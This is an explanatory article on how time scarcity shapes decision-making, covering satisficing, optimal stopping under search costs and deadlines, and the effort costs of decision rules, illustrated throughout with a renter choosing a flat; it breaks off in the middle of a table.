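# Time scarcity and heuristic decision-making: how limited time narrows deliberation and favours good-enough choices

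## What it means to decide with too little time

Time scarcity means having less time than one feels one needs, for a single task or across one's life. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied whether people short of time stop searching sooner, use less information, consider fewer options and settle for one that is good enough. Much of this work goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who argued in the 1950s that people usually lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option and look for an acceptable one instead. More recently, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir have argued that people who are short of something focus their attention on the pressing problem and neglect others, which the two call tunneling.

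### The steps of a decision

A renter with one hour to choose a flat has to find some flats, gather information on them, evaluate it, and at some point stop and sign. The flats are her options, and the features on which she compares them, such as rent, distance to work and the state of the kitchen, are their attributes. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly divides the process into search, integration and stopping. In practice, she may return to an earlier step, such as going back to the listings after seeing a bad kitchen. Each step takes time, and a shortage of time can affect any of them.

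Someone with only an hour to choose a flat may cut her deliberation short in several ways. She may consider fewer options by reading only the first page of listings. She may look at many flats but compare fewer attributes, checking only the rent. She may have every figure she needs but evaluate them shallowly, never working out whether a lower rent makes up for a longer commute. She may stop early and sign for the third flat because it is good enough. She may also attend to fewer problems during that hour, leaving a letter from her bank unopened.

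"Narrower deliberation" can mean any of these, and they do not have to change together. A renter who checks only the rent can get through forty flats in her hour, far more than one who studies each flat in full. So evidence that hurried people use fewer attributes does not show that they look at fewer options, and may even suggest that they look at more.

Unhurried people, with whom the hurried renter is compared, do not search exhaustively either. Most participants in *Seeking Socially Responsible Consumers* (2026) described purchases on which they had spent two to four hours over about a week, considering two or three options. A few had compared ten or more. These are self-reports about fairly demanding purchases, so they may overstate ordinary effort. Even so, someone who would consider only three options with a week to spare has little room to cut that number when time is short.

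### Deadlines, time pressure and the cost of time

A deadline is a fixed limit on the time available, whether or not the person feels pressed by it. Time pressure is having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task needs. If the renter needs forty minutes, her one-hour deadline puts her under no time pressure.

Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, tried to find out what the feeling of pressure depends on. Participants read descriptions of tasks, each with a time required and a time available, and rated how much pressure they would feel. The researchers then compared three formulas, one based on the ratio of the two times, one on the difference between them, and one on the relative difference, which fitted the ratings best. Peta Masters and colleagues, in a paper on deception in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and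 colleagues (2026), give the winning formula, which rests on ratings from 197 people:

felt pressure = J((time required − time available) / time required)

Here J only converts the fraction to whatever rating scale the participants used. If the renter needs three hours and has one, she is two hours short and the fraction is two thirds. Someone who needs ten hours and has eight is also two hours short, but the fraction is one fifth. A formula based on the difference alone would predict the same pressure for both.

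The ratings were for imagined tasks, and the researchers told people how long each task would take, but nobody tells the renter how long her decision will take. The time she needs depends on how thorough she means to be, so two people can feel differently about the same deadline. The working paper *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) cites evidence that people who try to examine everything and pick the best feel more pressed by a given deadline than people who take the first satisfactory option.

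In experiments too, a deadline does not always make people feel short of time. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) had 109 medical students and clinicians search the medical literature for answers to 16 clinical questions, with three, six or nine minutes for each. The researchers based these limits on an earlier study, in which an answer took 6.1 minutes on average, and expected them to create time pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions respectively. Everyone got as many three-minute questions as nine-minute ones, so the expected overall rate was about 50%. Participants reported having too little time in 580 of 1,653 cases, or 35%.

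One remedy is to fit the limit to the person. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, the researchers timed each participant during practice and set the limits accordingly, so that fast and slow participants would both run short of time. Godinho, Prada and Garrido (2016), in *Under pressure*, object instead that researchers typically equate time pressure with the minutes they allow. Someone booking a room online may see warnings that the room may go or the discount may end. Godinho and colleagues argue that the two warnings may change behaviour in different ways, and tested them separately.

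A person can also be short of time without a deadline. The opportunity cost of time is what she loses with each further moment of deciding. If other renters are taking the good flats one by one, for example, she has fewer to choose from the longer she waits. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996) point out in *When time is money* that she can then err by deciding too soon or by delaying too long. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, hold that every decision has some opportunity cost of time.

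*Spending time vs money* (2012) cites research in which people did not consider the opportunity cost of their time when nobody mentioned it, and underestimated it when somebody did. When the cost is obvious, it seems to affect decisions much as a deadline does. In *Inferences under time pressure*, Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008) created high time pressure by limiting the time for each choice or by making slowness costly, and the same simple rule best predicted people's answers in both cases.

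Time scarcity is the broadest of the four terms. It covers the renter's hour, but also a parent's feeling that every week is too short, even with no deadline today. A person can also face a tight deadline in an otherwise empty month. Researchers who give people sixty seconds to make a choice can learn something about the renter's hour, but much less about the parent's week.

### Stress and lack of time

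A short deadline leaves too little time for some of the work of deciding. It may also make the person anxious, which can distract her however many minutes she has. Maule and Summers mention that keeping track of the time may also use up mental resources. The remedy depends on the cause. A renter who has too few minutes needs a longer deadline, but if stress is the problem, a calmer estate agent might help as much.

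Most experiments don't separate the effect of having less time from the effect of feeling short of it. In the clinical study, participants who said they had too little time reported more stress and got 41% of answers right, compared with 65% where they had more than enough. The questions themselves explain little of this gap, because the same people had scored 31% and 36% when answering from memory. But the comparison doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the lower score.

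Some researchers have varied whether people believe they have enough time while keeping the actual time the same. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Everyone had two seconds per card. One group was told that this was typically enough time to learn the task, and the other that it typically was not. On average, the first group drew 22 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, while the second drew only 9 more. The groups' scores overlapped considerably, with a standard deviation of about 30 in each group. Stress is one possible reason for the difference, but students who hear that they probably cannot learn a task may also try less hard. DeDonno and Demaree leave the explanation open.

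In *The Hassled Decision Maker*, Mann and Tan (1993) gave 162 students enough time to make a decision but made some of them feel hurried. The hurried students still came up with fewer objectives and options, and considered fewer consequences. Mann and Tan suggest that stress may be one reason, along with clock-watching, a wish to have the matter settled, and resentment at being told to rush.

In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025) had 226 participants trace routes on unfamiliar maps. They independently varied the total time (25 or 35 minutes), the length of forced waits (short or long) and the messages participants saw ("not urgent" or "urgent, hurry up!!!"). Only the messages raised reported stress, and they also shortened the time people spent planning before the first click. Lost time could still matter when it limits individual decisions.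 In this study, participants completed as many maps as they could for a small bonus on each, so a shorter session meant fewer maps but did not force them to cut any single decision short.

The opposite test adds stress without reducing the time available. In *Probabilistic Inferences Under Emotional Stress*, Wichary, Mata and Rieskamp (2015) upset participants with unpleasant pictures, who then searched for less information and leaned towards simpler strategies. Stress alone can therefore narrow a search, but this does not show that stress is the whole effect of a deadline. Deadlines also do more than upset people. Maule and Summers describe an earlier experiment in which participants working to a deadline felt more anxious but also more energetic.

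How people judge their choices afterwards may depend more on whether they felt rushed than on how much time they had. Inbar, Botti and Hanko report four studies of people choosing from smaller or larger sets of options in *Decision speed and choice regret*. Participants felt more regret after choosing from larger sets, and the feeling of having rushed accounted for the difference. When they believed they had had enough time, the size of the set did not affect their regret.

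### Bounded rationality, satisficing and heuristics

Simon used the term bounded rationality for his general view that understanding how people choose requires accounting for their limited time, information and computing power. He was arguing against theories that assumed decision-makers had none of these limits. Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, compares the mind in such theories to a "Laplacean demon", an imaginary being with unlimited time and knowledge.

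Satisficing is the best-known procedure to come out of this view. The renter sets a standard, called her aspiration level, such as a rent below €900 and a commute under half an hour. She takes the first flat that meets it instead of looking for the best one. One can calculate how high she should set the standard, given that each further viewing takes time.

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. Someone following "take the cheapest" compares flats only on rent, while someone satisficing ignores every flat after the first acceptable one. Plenty of people with a free week would choose a flat this way, so to show that a lack of time pushes people towards heuristics, researchers have to compare hurried and unhurried people facing the same choice.

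### How researchers observe deliberation

A person's final choice shows little about how they reached it. A renter who signs for the third flat they saw may have compared thirty flats or stopped looking after three.

The classic tool is the information board, a grid with one row for each option and one column for each attribute. The entries are hidden, and the participant opens them one at a time, now usually on a computer that logs which cells she opens, in what order and for how long. On a board with five flats and five attributes, two people might each open ten of the 25 cells, one reading everything about two flats and the other reading the rent and distance for all five. Both have gathered the same amount of information, but the log shows that the first ignored three flats and the second ignored three attributes. The board cannot show how people find options, because the experimenter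 supplies them, and a participant may open a cell without using the information in it.

Eye tracking serves a similar purpose without hiding anything. A camera follows the gaze and records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, recorded where people looked first, how many fixations each option received and how long these lasted in total. Their 26 participants chose between a certain sum and a gamble, either within one second or with no limit, and made fewer and shorter fixations under the limit. The limit itself explains part of this result, because total looking time in a one-second trial cannot exceed one second. What people look at first and how they divide their looking between the options are better evidence of whether they search differently.

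Response times are even easier to collect, because any computer can record them without the participant noticing. But Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn against assuming that a fast answer is intuitive, and note that a very fast answer may come from someone who is not taking the experiment seriously.

None of these methods records the reasoning itself. To study it, researchers ask people to think aloud as they decide and then analyse the transcripts. This works better for slow decisions than for hurried ones, because talking takes time and so adds to the time pressure the researchers are studying.

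Interviews and questionnaires can cover decisions that a laboratory cannot stage. Maule and Summers note that laboratory work on time pressure has mostly had students choose between imaginary flats or gambles. They instead asked 220 people, most of them experienced managers, to describe a recent decision they had made under time pressure and to rate how far they had used each of 37 ways of coping. This method can reveal behaviour that an experiment rules out. For example, Summers (2020) reports that people sometimes challenge the deadline, especially when it is flexible, which a participant facing a countdown cannot do. *Coping with Uncertainty* uses a similar approach, sorting 102 self-reports by the kind of uncertainty people faced and what they did about it. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, collect models and methods for studying decisions in the field,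 where conditions differ from those in traditional decision research. The weakness of all self-reports is that they rely on memory. People may recall a tidier process than the one they went through, and may never have noticed what they left out.

To measure how many options people can think of, researchers ask them to list their ideas and count the answers, as Mann and Tan did with objectives, options and consequences. A count doesn't measure whether the ideas are good. If the hurried group also has less time to write, its lists may be shorter only because people couldn't write down everything they thought of.

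## When to stop looking: satisficing and the cost of time

A renter who wanted the best flat in the city could go on looking for months, because new ones keep coming up. She has to stop at some point, and presumably she should stop sooner when time is short. Whether she should also settle for a worse flat depends on how much time and money each viewing takes and whether she can go back to flats she has turned down.

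### What full optimisation asks for

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the "economic man" of traditional theory, who picks whichever option ranks highest on his scale of preferences. According to Simon, to choose this way a person must know his options and exactly what outcomes each could have. He must also put a value on each outcome, and be able to rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good. If he wants to maximise expected value, he also needs the probability of each outcome.

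A renter who met these demands would know before moving in how noisy the neighbours were, and how many extra minutes of commuting a second bedroom was worth to her. Simon points out that the scheme does not allow for unanticipated consequences.

Simon knew of no evidence that people make these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He allowed that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious one, but thought it reasonable to look for simpler procedures that people might actually use. He based his own proposals on "casual empiricism", or everyday observation, and did not claim that people always simplify in these ways.

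Simon used chess to show how much work a simpler procedure can save. In the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, even if it wasn't the best move, and dropped it if one of the opponent's replies spoiled it. In the two positions he tried, he examined fewer than 100 lines of play.

### How an aspiration level ends a search

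Simon's main simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then count as equally good, though any sensible seller prefers the second. Simon defends the simplification by pointing out that the seller may have to answer each offer before he hears the next, and so never get to choose between the two. He adds that if extra money brings less and less satisfaction, a two-way split may be close enough to the seller's real preferences.

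A person can also set a separate level for each attribute. Simon mentions someone comparing jobs on salary, climate and pleasantness, which have no common unit. Similarly, the renter who wants a rent below €900 and a commute under half an hour can check each flat against both limits without working out how many euros a minute of commuting is worth. This saves her time on each flat as well as on the whole search.

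If she views flats one by one, she stops at the first that is good enough. The flat she gets therefore depends on the order in which she sees them, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that order.

Her limits may be too strict or too lax for the market. Simon suggests what he calls a "vague principle" for adjusting them: the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If six flats in a row fail, the renter might raise her rent limit to €950. If the first three all pass, she might also insist on a balcony. Over a series of choices, her aspiration level should drift towards a point that only a few flats reach.

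She could also respond to failure by widening the search, for example to another district. Simon expected more persistent people to rely more on finding new options and less on lowering their standards. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, they were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options given and tried to invent safer ones.

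Simon did not apply this to deadlines, but it suggests that someone in a hurry will tend to lower her standard rather than search another district, even if she would have kept looking with a free week. Searching takes time, while lowering a standard takes almost none.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the word "satisficing" to Simon's follow-up article a year later, in 1956. In it, he showed that a creature with very limited mental powers could survive by satisficing, provided its strategy suited its surroundings. He also pointed out that psychologists' theories of learning assumed a much simpler mind than economists' theories of choice. In the few situations where researchers had compared their predictions, the learning theories had done rather better.

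A study of used-car dealers shows aspiration levels falling with time in a real market. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. This produces what they call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer charges less for whichever of two nearly identical cars has been on the lot longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competition waited less time before each cut. Artinger and colleagues explain that these dealers learn sooner that a car won't sell at its current price.

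### The best standard when each look costs time

Simon's renter finds her standard by trial and error. Under the theory of optimal search, she would calculate the standard that gives the best result on average, but to do that she would need to know what the options are like and how much time or money each look takes.

Suppose the renter scores every flat between 0 and 1, and all scores are equally likely. Each viewing takes time she could have spent on something else worth c on the same scale. She can view as many flats as she likes, but doesn't know a flat's score until she sees it. If the best flat so far scores z, another viewing helps only if the next flat scores higher. The chance of that is 1 − z, and the improvement then averages (1 − z)/2. Her expected gain from one more viewing is therefore (1 − z)²/2.

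She should keep looking while this gain exceeds c and stop once it no longer does. The two are equal when

z = 1 − √(2c)

and this z is her acceptance standard, which economists call a reservation level. Since each flat has a chance of 1 − z of passing, she needs 1/(1 − z) viewings on average.

With c = 0.02, the standard is 0.8. A renter who has found a flat scoring 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of improving on it, by 0.1 on average, so another viewing brings an expected gain of 0.02, equal to c. She views five flats on average. If her time becomes four times as valuable, c rises to 0.08, her standard drops to 0.6 and she views 2.5 flats on average. The average score of the flat she takes falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. So even without a deadline, she searches less and accepts worse flats when her time is more valuable, but the loss in quality is proportionally smaller than the cut in searching.

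She also loses little if her standard is somewhat wrong. The table shows how she would do with different standards if each viewing lowered her result by 0.02.

| Standard | Average number of viewings | Average score of the flat she takes | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
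| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Any standard from 0.6 to 0.9 gets her within 0.05 of the best possible result. But with a standard of 0.95, she views twenty flats on average, and the time this takes offsets much of what she gains.

The optimal searcher and Simon's satisficer both take the first option that meets a standard, but they respond differently to bad luck. The optimal searcher already knows how flats are distributed, so she learns nothing from seeing six poor ones and keeps her standard at 0.8. The satisficer lowers hers, which is sensible if she doesn't know the market, because six poor flats are then evidence that good ones are rare.

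Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, derive the same kind of rule for any distribution of values. In their model, the searcher can return to any option she has seen. The best standard then falls as the cost of searching rises, but does not depend on how many options there are or how many she has left to examine.

### What a deadline changes

Suppose that viewings cost nothing but the renter has time for only four, and that any flat she turns down goes to someone else. In his appendix, Simon solves this kind of problem for the man selling his house. On any day, the lowest price the seller should accept equals what he can expect to get if he waits and sets his later prices well. If he is sure to sell on the last day, he can work out each day's price backwards from there.

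The renter can do the same. If she reaches the fourth flat she must take it, and it will score 0.5 on average. So at the third flat, she should accept anything above 0.5.

At the second flat she has two looks left. If she turns it down, there is an even chance that the third flat will beat 0.5, and if it does, it averages 0.75. Otherwise she goes on to the fourth and expects 0.5. Her standard for the second flat is therefore the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625. In general, if she can expect v with some number of looks left, she can expect (1 + v²)/2 with one more. This gives a standard of 0.695 for the first flat, when she has three looks left.

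Her standard therefore falls from 0.695 to 0.625 to 0.5 as the viewings run out, and she takes the last flat whatever its score. She has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the last flat. A shorter deadline also lowers the standard she starts with. With time for ten viewings, she should turn down any first flat that scores below about 0.85.

If instead the landlords will hold the flats for her and looking is free, she loses nothing by seeing another, so she should see all four and take the best. The deadline gives her no reason to settle early. It leaves her worse off only because it cuts the number of flats she can see from ten to four, which lowers the average score of the best one from 0.91 to 0.80.

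If she can go back to earlier flats but each viewing lowers her payoff by 0.02, her standard is again 0.8 and stays there until time runs out. If she hasn't found such a flat by then, she takes the best she has seen. So a deadline alone doesn't explain why people in an experiment settle early when they can return to every option. Looking must take some effort, or they are following a rule of thumb.

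These calculations assume that the renter knows what scores to expect. In the secretary problem, a person knows only how each option ranks against those she has already seen, and she cannot return to one she has passed up. Artinger and colleagues describe the rule that gives her the best chance of getting the best option, which is to look at the first 37% without accepting any and then take the first one that beats them all. She uses the early options only to set her aspiration level.

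Participants in experiments on such problems tend to stop earlier than the rule prescribes. Todd and Miller found that other goals, such as getting the highest average value, call for a shorter search, so stopping early isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. Someone who wants a good flat and doesn't mind missing the very best one may be right to do it.

### Do people stop at a set standard?

Caplin and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people who miss the best option stopped at the first good one or looked at all of them and misjudged their values.

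Each option was a sum of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so students at New York University had to work out what it was worth. The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either three or seven operations. The students knew how the values were distributed. Most options were worth little, the average was about $4, and none was worth more than $35.

In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They still missed the best option in nearly 38% of rounds, though it was in plain view, and gave up $3.12 a round on average, or 17% of what they could have had. With forty options and seven operations, they missed it in 65% of rounds.

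The second experiment tracked the search as it happened. Its 76 participants could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. Their payment depended on the option they had selected at a moment the computer secretly picked, more often early in the round than late. This gave them good reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, so the researchers could infer from each switch that a participant had found an option they thought was better.

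If people evaluate options one at a time and keep the best so far, they should switch only to more valuable options. For almost 70% of participants, more than 90% of the data fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues classed 68 of the 76 participants as sequential searchers because their switches fitted the pattern far better than random switches would have.

The researchers then estimated the value at which these 68 people stopped. With three operations per option, it was $9.54 for ten options, $11.18 for twenty and $15.54 for forty. With seven operations, it was $6.36, $9.95 and $10.84. People generally carried on when their current option was worth less than this value and stopped when it was worth more. This rule described about 86% of the observations with three operations and 78% with seven, compared with 50% for stopping at random. It assumes that everyone has the same standard in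 the same kind of round, and it described some participants very badly.

Caplin and colleagues also tested two other explanations. The first was that people search for a fixed time and then take the best option found. However, participants whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, while those who kept switching searched for much longer. The second was that people look at every option but make arithmetic errors. When the researchers simulated this with errors large enough to fit the choices, the simulated participants missed the best of forty options 44% of the time in the seven-operation task, compared with 81% for the real participants.

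Most of these students stopped searching once an option met their standard, but that standard was not always the one that optimal search prescribes. They lowered it when the sums were harder, as they should have. They also raised it when there were more options, though the optimal standard does not depend on the number of options.

Under this payment scheme, it became less and less likely as a round went on that the computer's chosen moment was still to come, so further searching was worth less. An optimal searcher would have lowered her standard as the seconds passed. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this, and a fixed standard fitted the data better than a falling one. Estimated standards were lower than in ordinary rounds, where only the final choice counted, in four of the six combinations of set size and difficulty. People may set a somewhat lower standard from the start when late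 searching is worth less, but they do not seem to adjust it as they search.

A further experiment imposed a two-minute deadline on the ordinary task, and anyone who ran over received no payment. Averaged over the six combinations, the 29 participants under the deadline missed the best option 39.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for those with no limit. This comparison cannot show whether the deadline lowered their standards or stopped them before they had finished.

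A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, so the choice can depend on the order of search. About half the participants in the second experiment worked down the screen, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. When the options on a screen varied in difficulty, people also tended to start with the easier sums.

Online shopping looks less like satisficing. In the lecture slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017), Dean sets out two predictions of the model. Satisficers should choose the last option they examined, unless they have looked at everything, and they should be less likely to keep searching the better their best option so far. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest examined a large set of browsing and purchase records and found that the prices people had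 seen did not affect whether they kept searching. Shoppers also returned to earlier finds in ways that did not fit sequential search.

The records fitted better with a shopper who decides in advance how many prices to check and then takes the best. If the renter searched this way, she would plan six viewings when each costs 0.02 and three when each costs 0.08, so a higher cost of time would still shorten her search. She would do a little worse than if she took the first flat that met a set standard, because she would keep to her plan even if the first flat were superb.

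De los Santos and colleagues tested a model in which shoppers already know the distribution of prices, as the students in the laboratory did. Shoppers who are still learning what a fair price is might well return to an earlier offer. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, gave participants much less than two minutes and found that they used a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing.

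### Is satisficing just optimising with the cost of time included?

The economist George Stigler made search a popular topic in economics in 1961 and treated it as an optimisation problem. A buyer keeps looking until another look would cost more than it is likely to gain. On this view, the renter who stops at the third flat is optimising after all, because her time counts as a cost.

Callebaut (2007) argues in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* that bounded rationality is about how people decide, and that satisficing is only one of the procedures it covers. He rejects a quick argument that economists use to dismiss Simon. They reason that bounded rationality comes down to satisficing, that satisficing is a theory of search that accounts for the resources computation uses, and that Simon therefore only made a small change to optimal search theory.

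Simon anticipated this argument. He accepted that if people could measure the value of options and the cost of finding them on one scale, they could work out how long to keep looking, but he objected that people generally do not know these costs. To set the best price for each day, his house seller would need "virtually complete information" about the offers he might get on all later days. Including the cost of time therefore gives the seller a harder problem, when he already lacked the means to solve the easier one. Simon thought a real seller would start high, watch the offers and adjust his price without calculating any probabilities.

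Artinger and colleagues think that each side is right about a different kind of situation. Under what they call risk, a person knows all the options, what could happen and how likely it is. The optimal strategy is then the benchmark, and satisficing can fall short of it. Under uncertainty, the person cannot list everything that might happen, as when planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Nobody can calculate the best plan, and simple rules sometimes do better than complicated ones. They put chess in a third group, where the rules are known but the calculation is too large for any person or machine.

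This helps, but a renter is usually somewhere in between, with a rough idea of the market and of what her time is worth. Her behaviour doesn't easily show whether she is optimising, because nobody else can observe how costly a viewing feels to her, and almost any stopping point is the best one for some cost. Changes in a searcher's standard are more informative. The students set higher standards for larger sets even though the cost of each look had not changed, which counts against exact optimisation. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may have been following a habit from everyday life, where looking at more of a large set helps them learn what is available. That is close to Simon's view of satisficing as a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings.

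Philosophers have asked whether choosing less than the best can be rational in itself. Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it can, even when the better option is just as easy to get. In his view, someone who has had enough to eat may rationally turn down another snack he would enjoy. David Schmidtz defended satisficing on narrower grounds, arguing that because a person has many goals and limited time, it makes sense to stop at "good enough" in one part of life and get on with the others. Michael Byron replied to such defences that if satisficing is rational because it serves a person's goals best overall, it is a form of optimising rather than an alternative to it.

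All three views allow the renter to stop at the third flat when she has other things to do. They differ when two acceptable flats are available at the same rent and one is plainly better. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, points out that satisficing distinguishes options only by whether they meet the threshold, so a norm of satisficing would let her take either. Simon's model does not imply this, since his house seller takes the highest of several acceptable offers received on one day. Simon later said that "best so far" captured the idea better than "good enough". Explaining why people in a hurry stop early requires a much weaker claim than Slote's.

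### Deciding how long to decide

Suppose the renter tries to follow Stigler's advice and work out how long to search. She has an hour to find a flat, so every minute of calculation leaves her a minute less for looking. She could first ask whether the calculation is worth making, but that takes time too. Lin describes the general pattern in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Every decision is made by some method, choosing that method is another decision, and so on without end. People do stop at some point, and the problem is to explain why it is rational to stop there.

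The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a version of this problem in 1949 against any rule for deciding rationally. It is most awkward for optimisers, because a renter who leaves out the time she spends calculating hasn't found the best plan overall, and including it requires another calculation.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a mathematical reply. He continues the regress through infinitely many levels and shows that this produces a model of all the options as the person sees them, including every way she could improve her view of them. Within that model, she must choose whichever option seems best to her, so an economist can assume, without contradiction, that people with limited rationality optimise in this sense. This defends the economist's model, but the renter cannot work through infinitely many levels in an hour.

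A prospective renter can follow Simon's procedure because, as he noted, a person who stops at the first satisfactory option never has to estimate what more information would cost. She still has to set an aspiration level, and deliberating about that would start the regress again. But she can instead begin with the rent her friends pay and adjust it as she sees what is on offer.

The arithmetic supports this. When each viewing took 0.02 off her result, any standard between 0.6 and 0.9 came within 0.05 of the best result, so she has little to gain from refining a reasonable guess. If she spent as long refining it as she would on two and a half viewings, she would lose 0.05, the most she could gain. But this depends on her having a rough idea of the market. Someone who has just moved to a new country might start with a standard of 0.95 and have no way of knowing that it was too high.

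Thorstad discusses a related puzzle. It sometimes seems rational for a person with limited time to deliberate in a way that leads her to act irrationally. Suppose the renter sensibly stops after three flats and takes one of them, but a cheaper and better flat was next on her list. One response is to relax the standards for rational action until her choice passes. Another is to call any choice rational if it came from rational deliberation. Thorstad prefers to judge the deliberation and the choice separately, so that the renter can have been right to stop looking and still have made the wrong choice.

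## How people evaluate options faster

Suppose the renter has stopped looking, has the details of four flats, and must choose one before the agent's office closes. If a full comparison would take too long, she can speed up in three ways. She can do the same work faster, which psychologists call acceleration. She can use what they call filtration, reading only the most important figures, such as the rents. Or she can switch to a rule for comparing the flats that takes fewer steps. At the extreme, she could pick a flat at random.

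A choice alone does not show how a person made it. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes experiments by Zakay and Wooler in which people under time pressure were less likely to choose the option with the highest total value. They may have switched to a simpler rule, or kept the old one and made more mistakes. To find out, researchers have to know what steps each rule involves and observe which steps people take.

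### Three rules, step by step

Someone using the weighted additive rule weights each attribute by its importance. For each option, she multiplies its rating on each attribute by that attribute's weight and adds up the results, keeping the option with the highest total so far. The rule is compensatory, meaning a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. Researchers often treat the rule as the standard of a good choice.

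The lexicographic rule is a much shorter way to choose. The decision-maker compares every option on the most important attribute and takes the best, moving to the second most important attribute only if there is a tie. The rule is noncompensatory, because an option that loses on the first attribute cannot make up for it on the others.

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, also starts with the most important attribute. Someone choosing a flat this way crosses off every flat that falls below her minimum for that attribute, rather than taking the flat that scores best on it. She then does the same with the second most important attribute, and so on until one flat remains. Her minimums work like a satisficer's aspiration levels, but she checks all the flats against one minimum before going on to the next, whereas a satisficer checks one flat against all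 her minimums before looking at another.

### Counting the work

Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, measure how much work a rule takes by breaking it into small operations, such as reading a figure, multiplying, adding and comparing. The table below uses the numbers from one of their examples, with flats in place of job candidates. Ratings run from 2 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

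| | Rent (weight 6) | Commute (weight 4) | Kitchen (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| Flat B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| Flat C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| Flat D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

To score flat A by the weighted additive rule, the renter reads three weights and three ratings, multiplies three times and adds twice, for a total of 11 operations. Scoring four flats takes 44 operations, and finding the highest total takes three comparisons, which makes 47. This assumes she rereads the weights for each flat. If she remembered them after the first, she would need 38.

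Using the lexicographic rule, she reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find that rent matters most. She then reads the four rent ratings and makes three comparisons to find the best one. After these 12 operations, she chooses flat C, which also has the highest weighted total.

Now suppose her time runs out after 24 operations. With the weighted additive rule, she has scored only flats A and B and has just started on C. She takes A, which is the better of the two but only the third best of the four. With the lexicographic rule, she would have looked at all four flats with time to spare.

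Elimination by aspects falls in between. If she requires at least a 5 for rent, she needs 14 readings and comparisons to find the most important attribute, look up her minimum and check every flat against it. That leaves C and D, the two best flats. If she had to stop there and pick one at random, she would still get a better flat than A.

The short rules do well here partly because C, the flat with the best rent, also happens to be good in other ways. If C's commute rating were 2, its total would drop to 50, but the lexicographic rule would still select it.

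Bettman and colleagues tested whether such counts predict how long a decision takes. They trained seven adults to use six rules and had them make twenty choices with each. A computer showed each piece of information only if the participant was following the rule correctly. With four options and three attributes, a choice took an average of 48 seconds with the weighted additive rule, 19 with the lexicographic rule and 18 with elimination by aspects.

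The researchers estimated that a multiplication took about 2.2 seconds, a reading 1.2 seconds (including moving the mouse) and an addition 0.8 seconds. The number of each operation, weighted by its estimated time, explained 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for the number of readings alone. Each operation took about as long in one decision rule as in another, but the times differed between people. When participants could later choose however they liked, the three slowest at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly over the options and attributes, as people using simpler rules would. Seven people are too few to establish a link between slow arithmetic and simpler rules, but it makes sense that someone who multiplies slowly would avoid a rule that requires many multiplications.

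Short rules were not always easy to use. Two of the six rules, the weighted additive rule and elimination by aspects, caused more than half of the participants' errors, and elimination by aspects caused more than the weighted additive rule.

### Which rules survive a time limit

Payne and colleagues simulated ten strategies on a computer to see how good the choices from each would be if it had to stop early. The problems had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes, with random ratings. Time was limited to 150, 100 or 50 operations, including steps such as moving from one figure to the next. If time ran out, the simulation chose the best option so far or picked at random from those not yet eliminated, depending on the strategy.

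The researchers scored accuracy so that 0 matches a random pick and 1 matches the weighted additive rule with unlimited time. They used four kinds of problem, which differed in whether the attributes had similar or very different weights and whether a set of options could include one that was no better than another on any attribute. The table shows the average accuracy across all four.

| Rule | How it selects an option | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
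|---|---|---|---|---|
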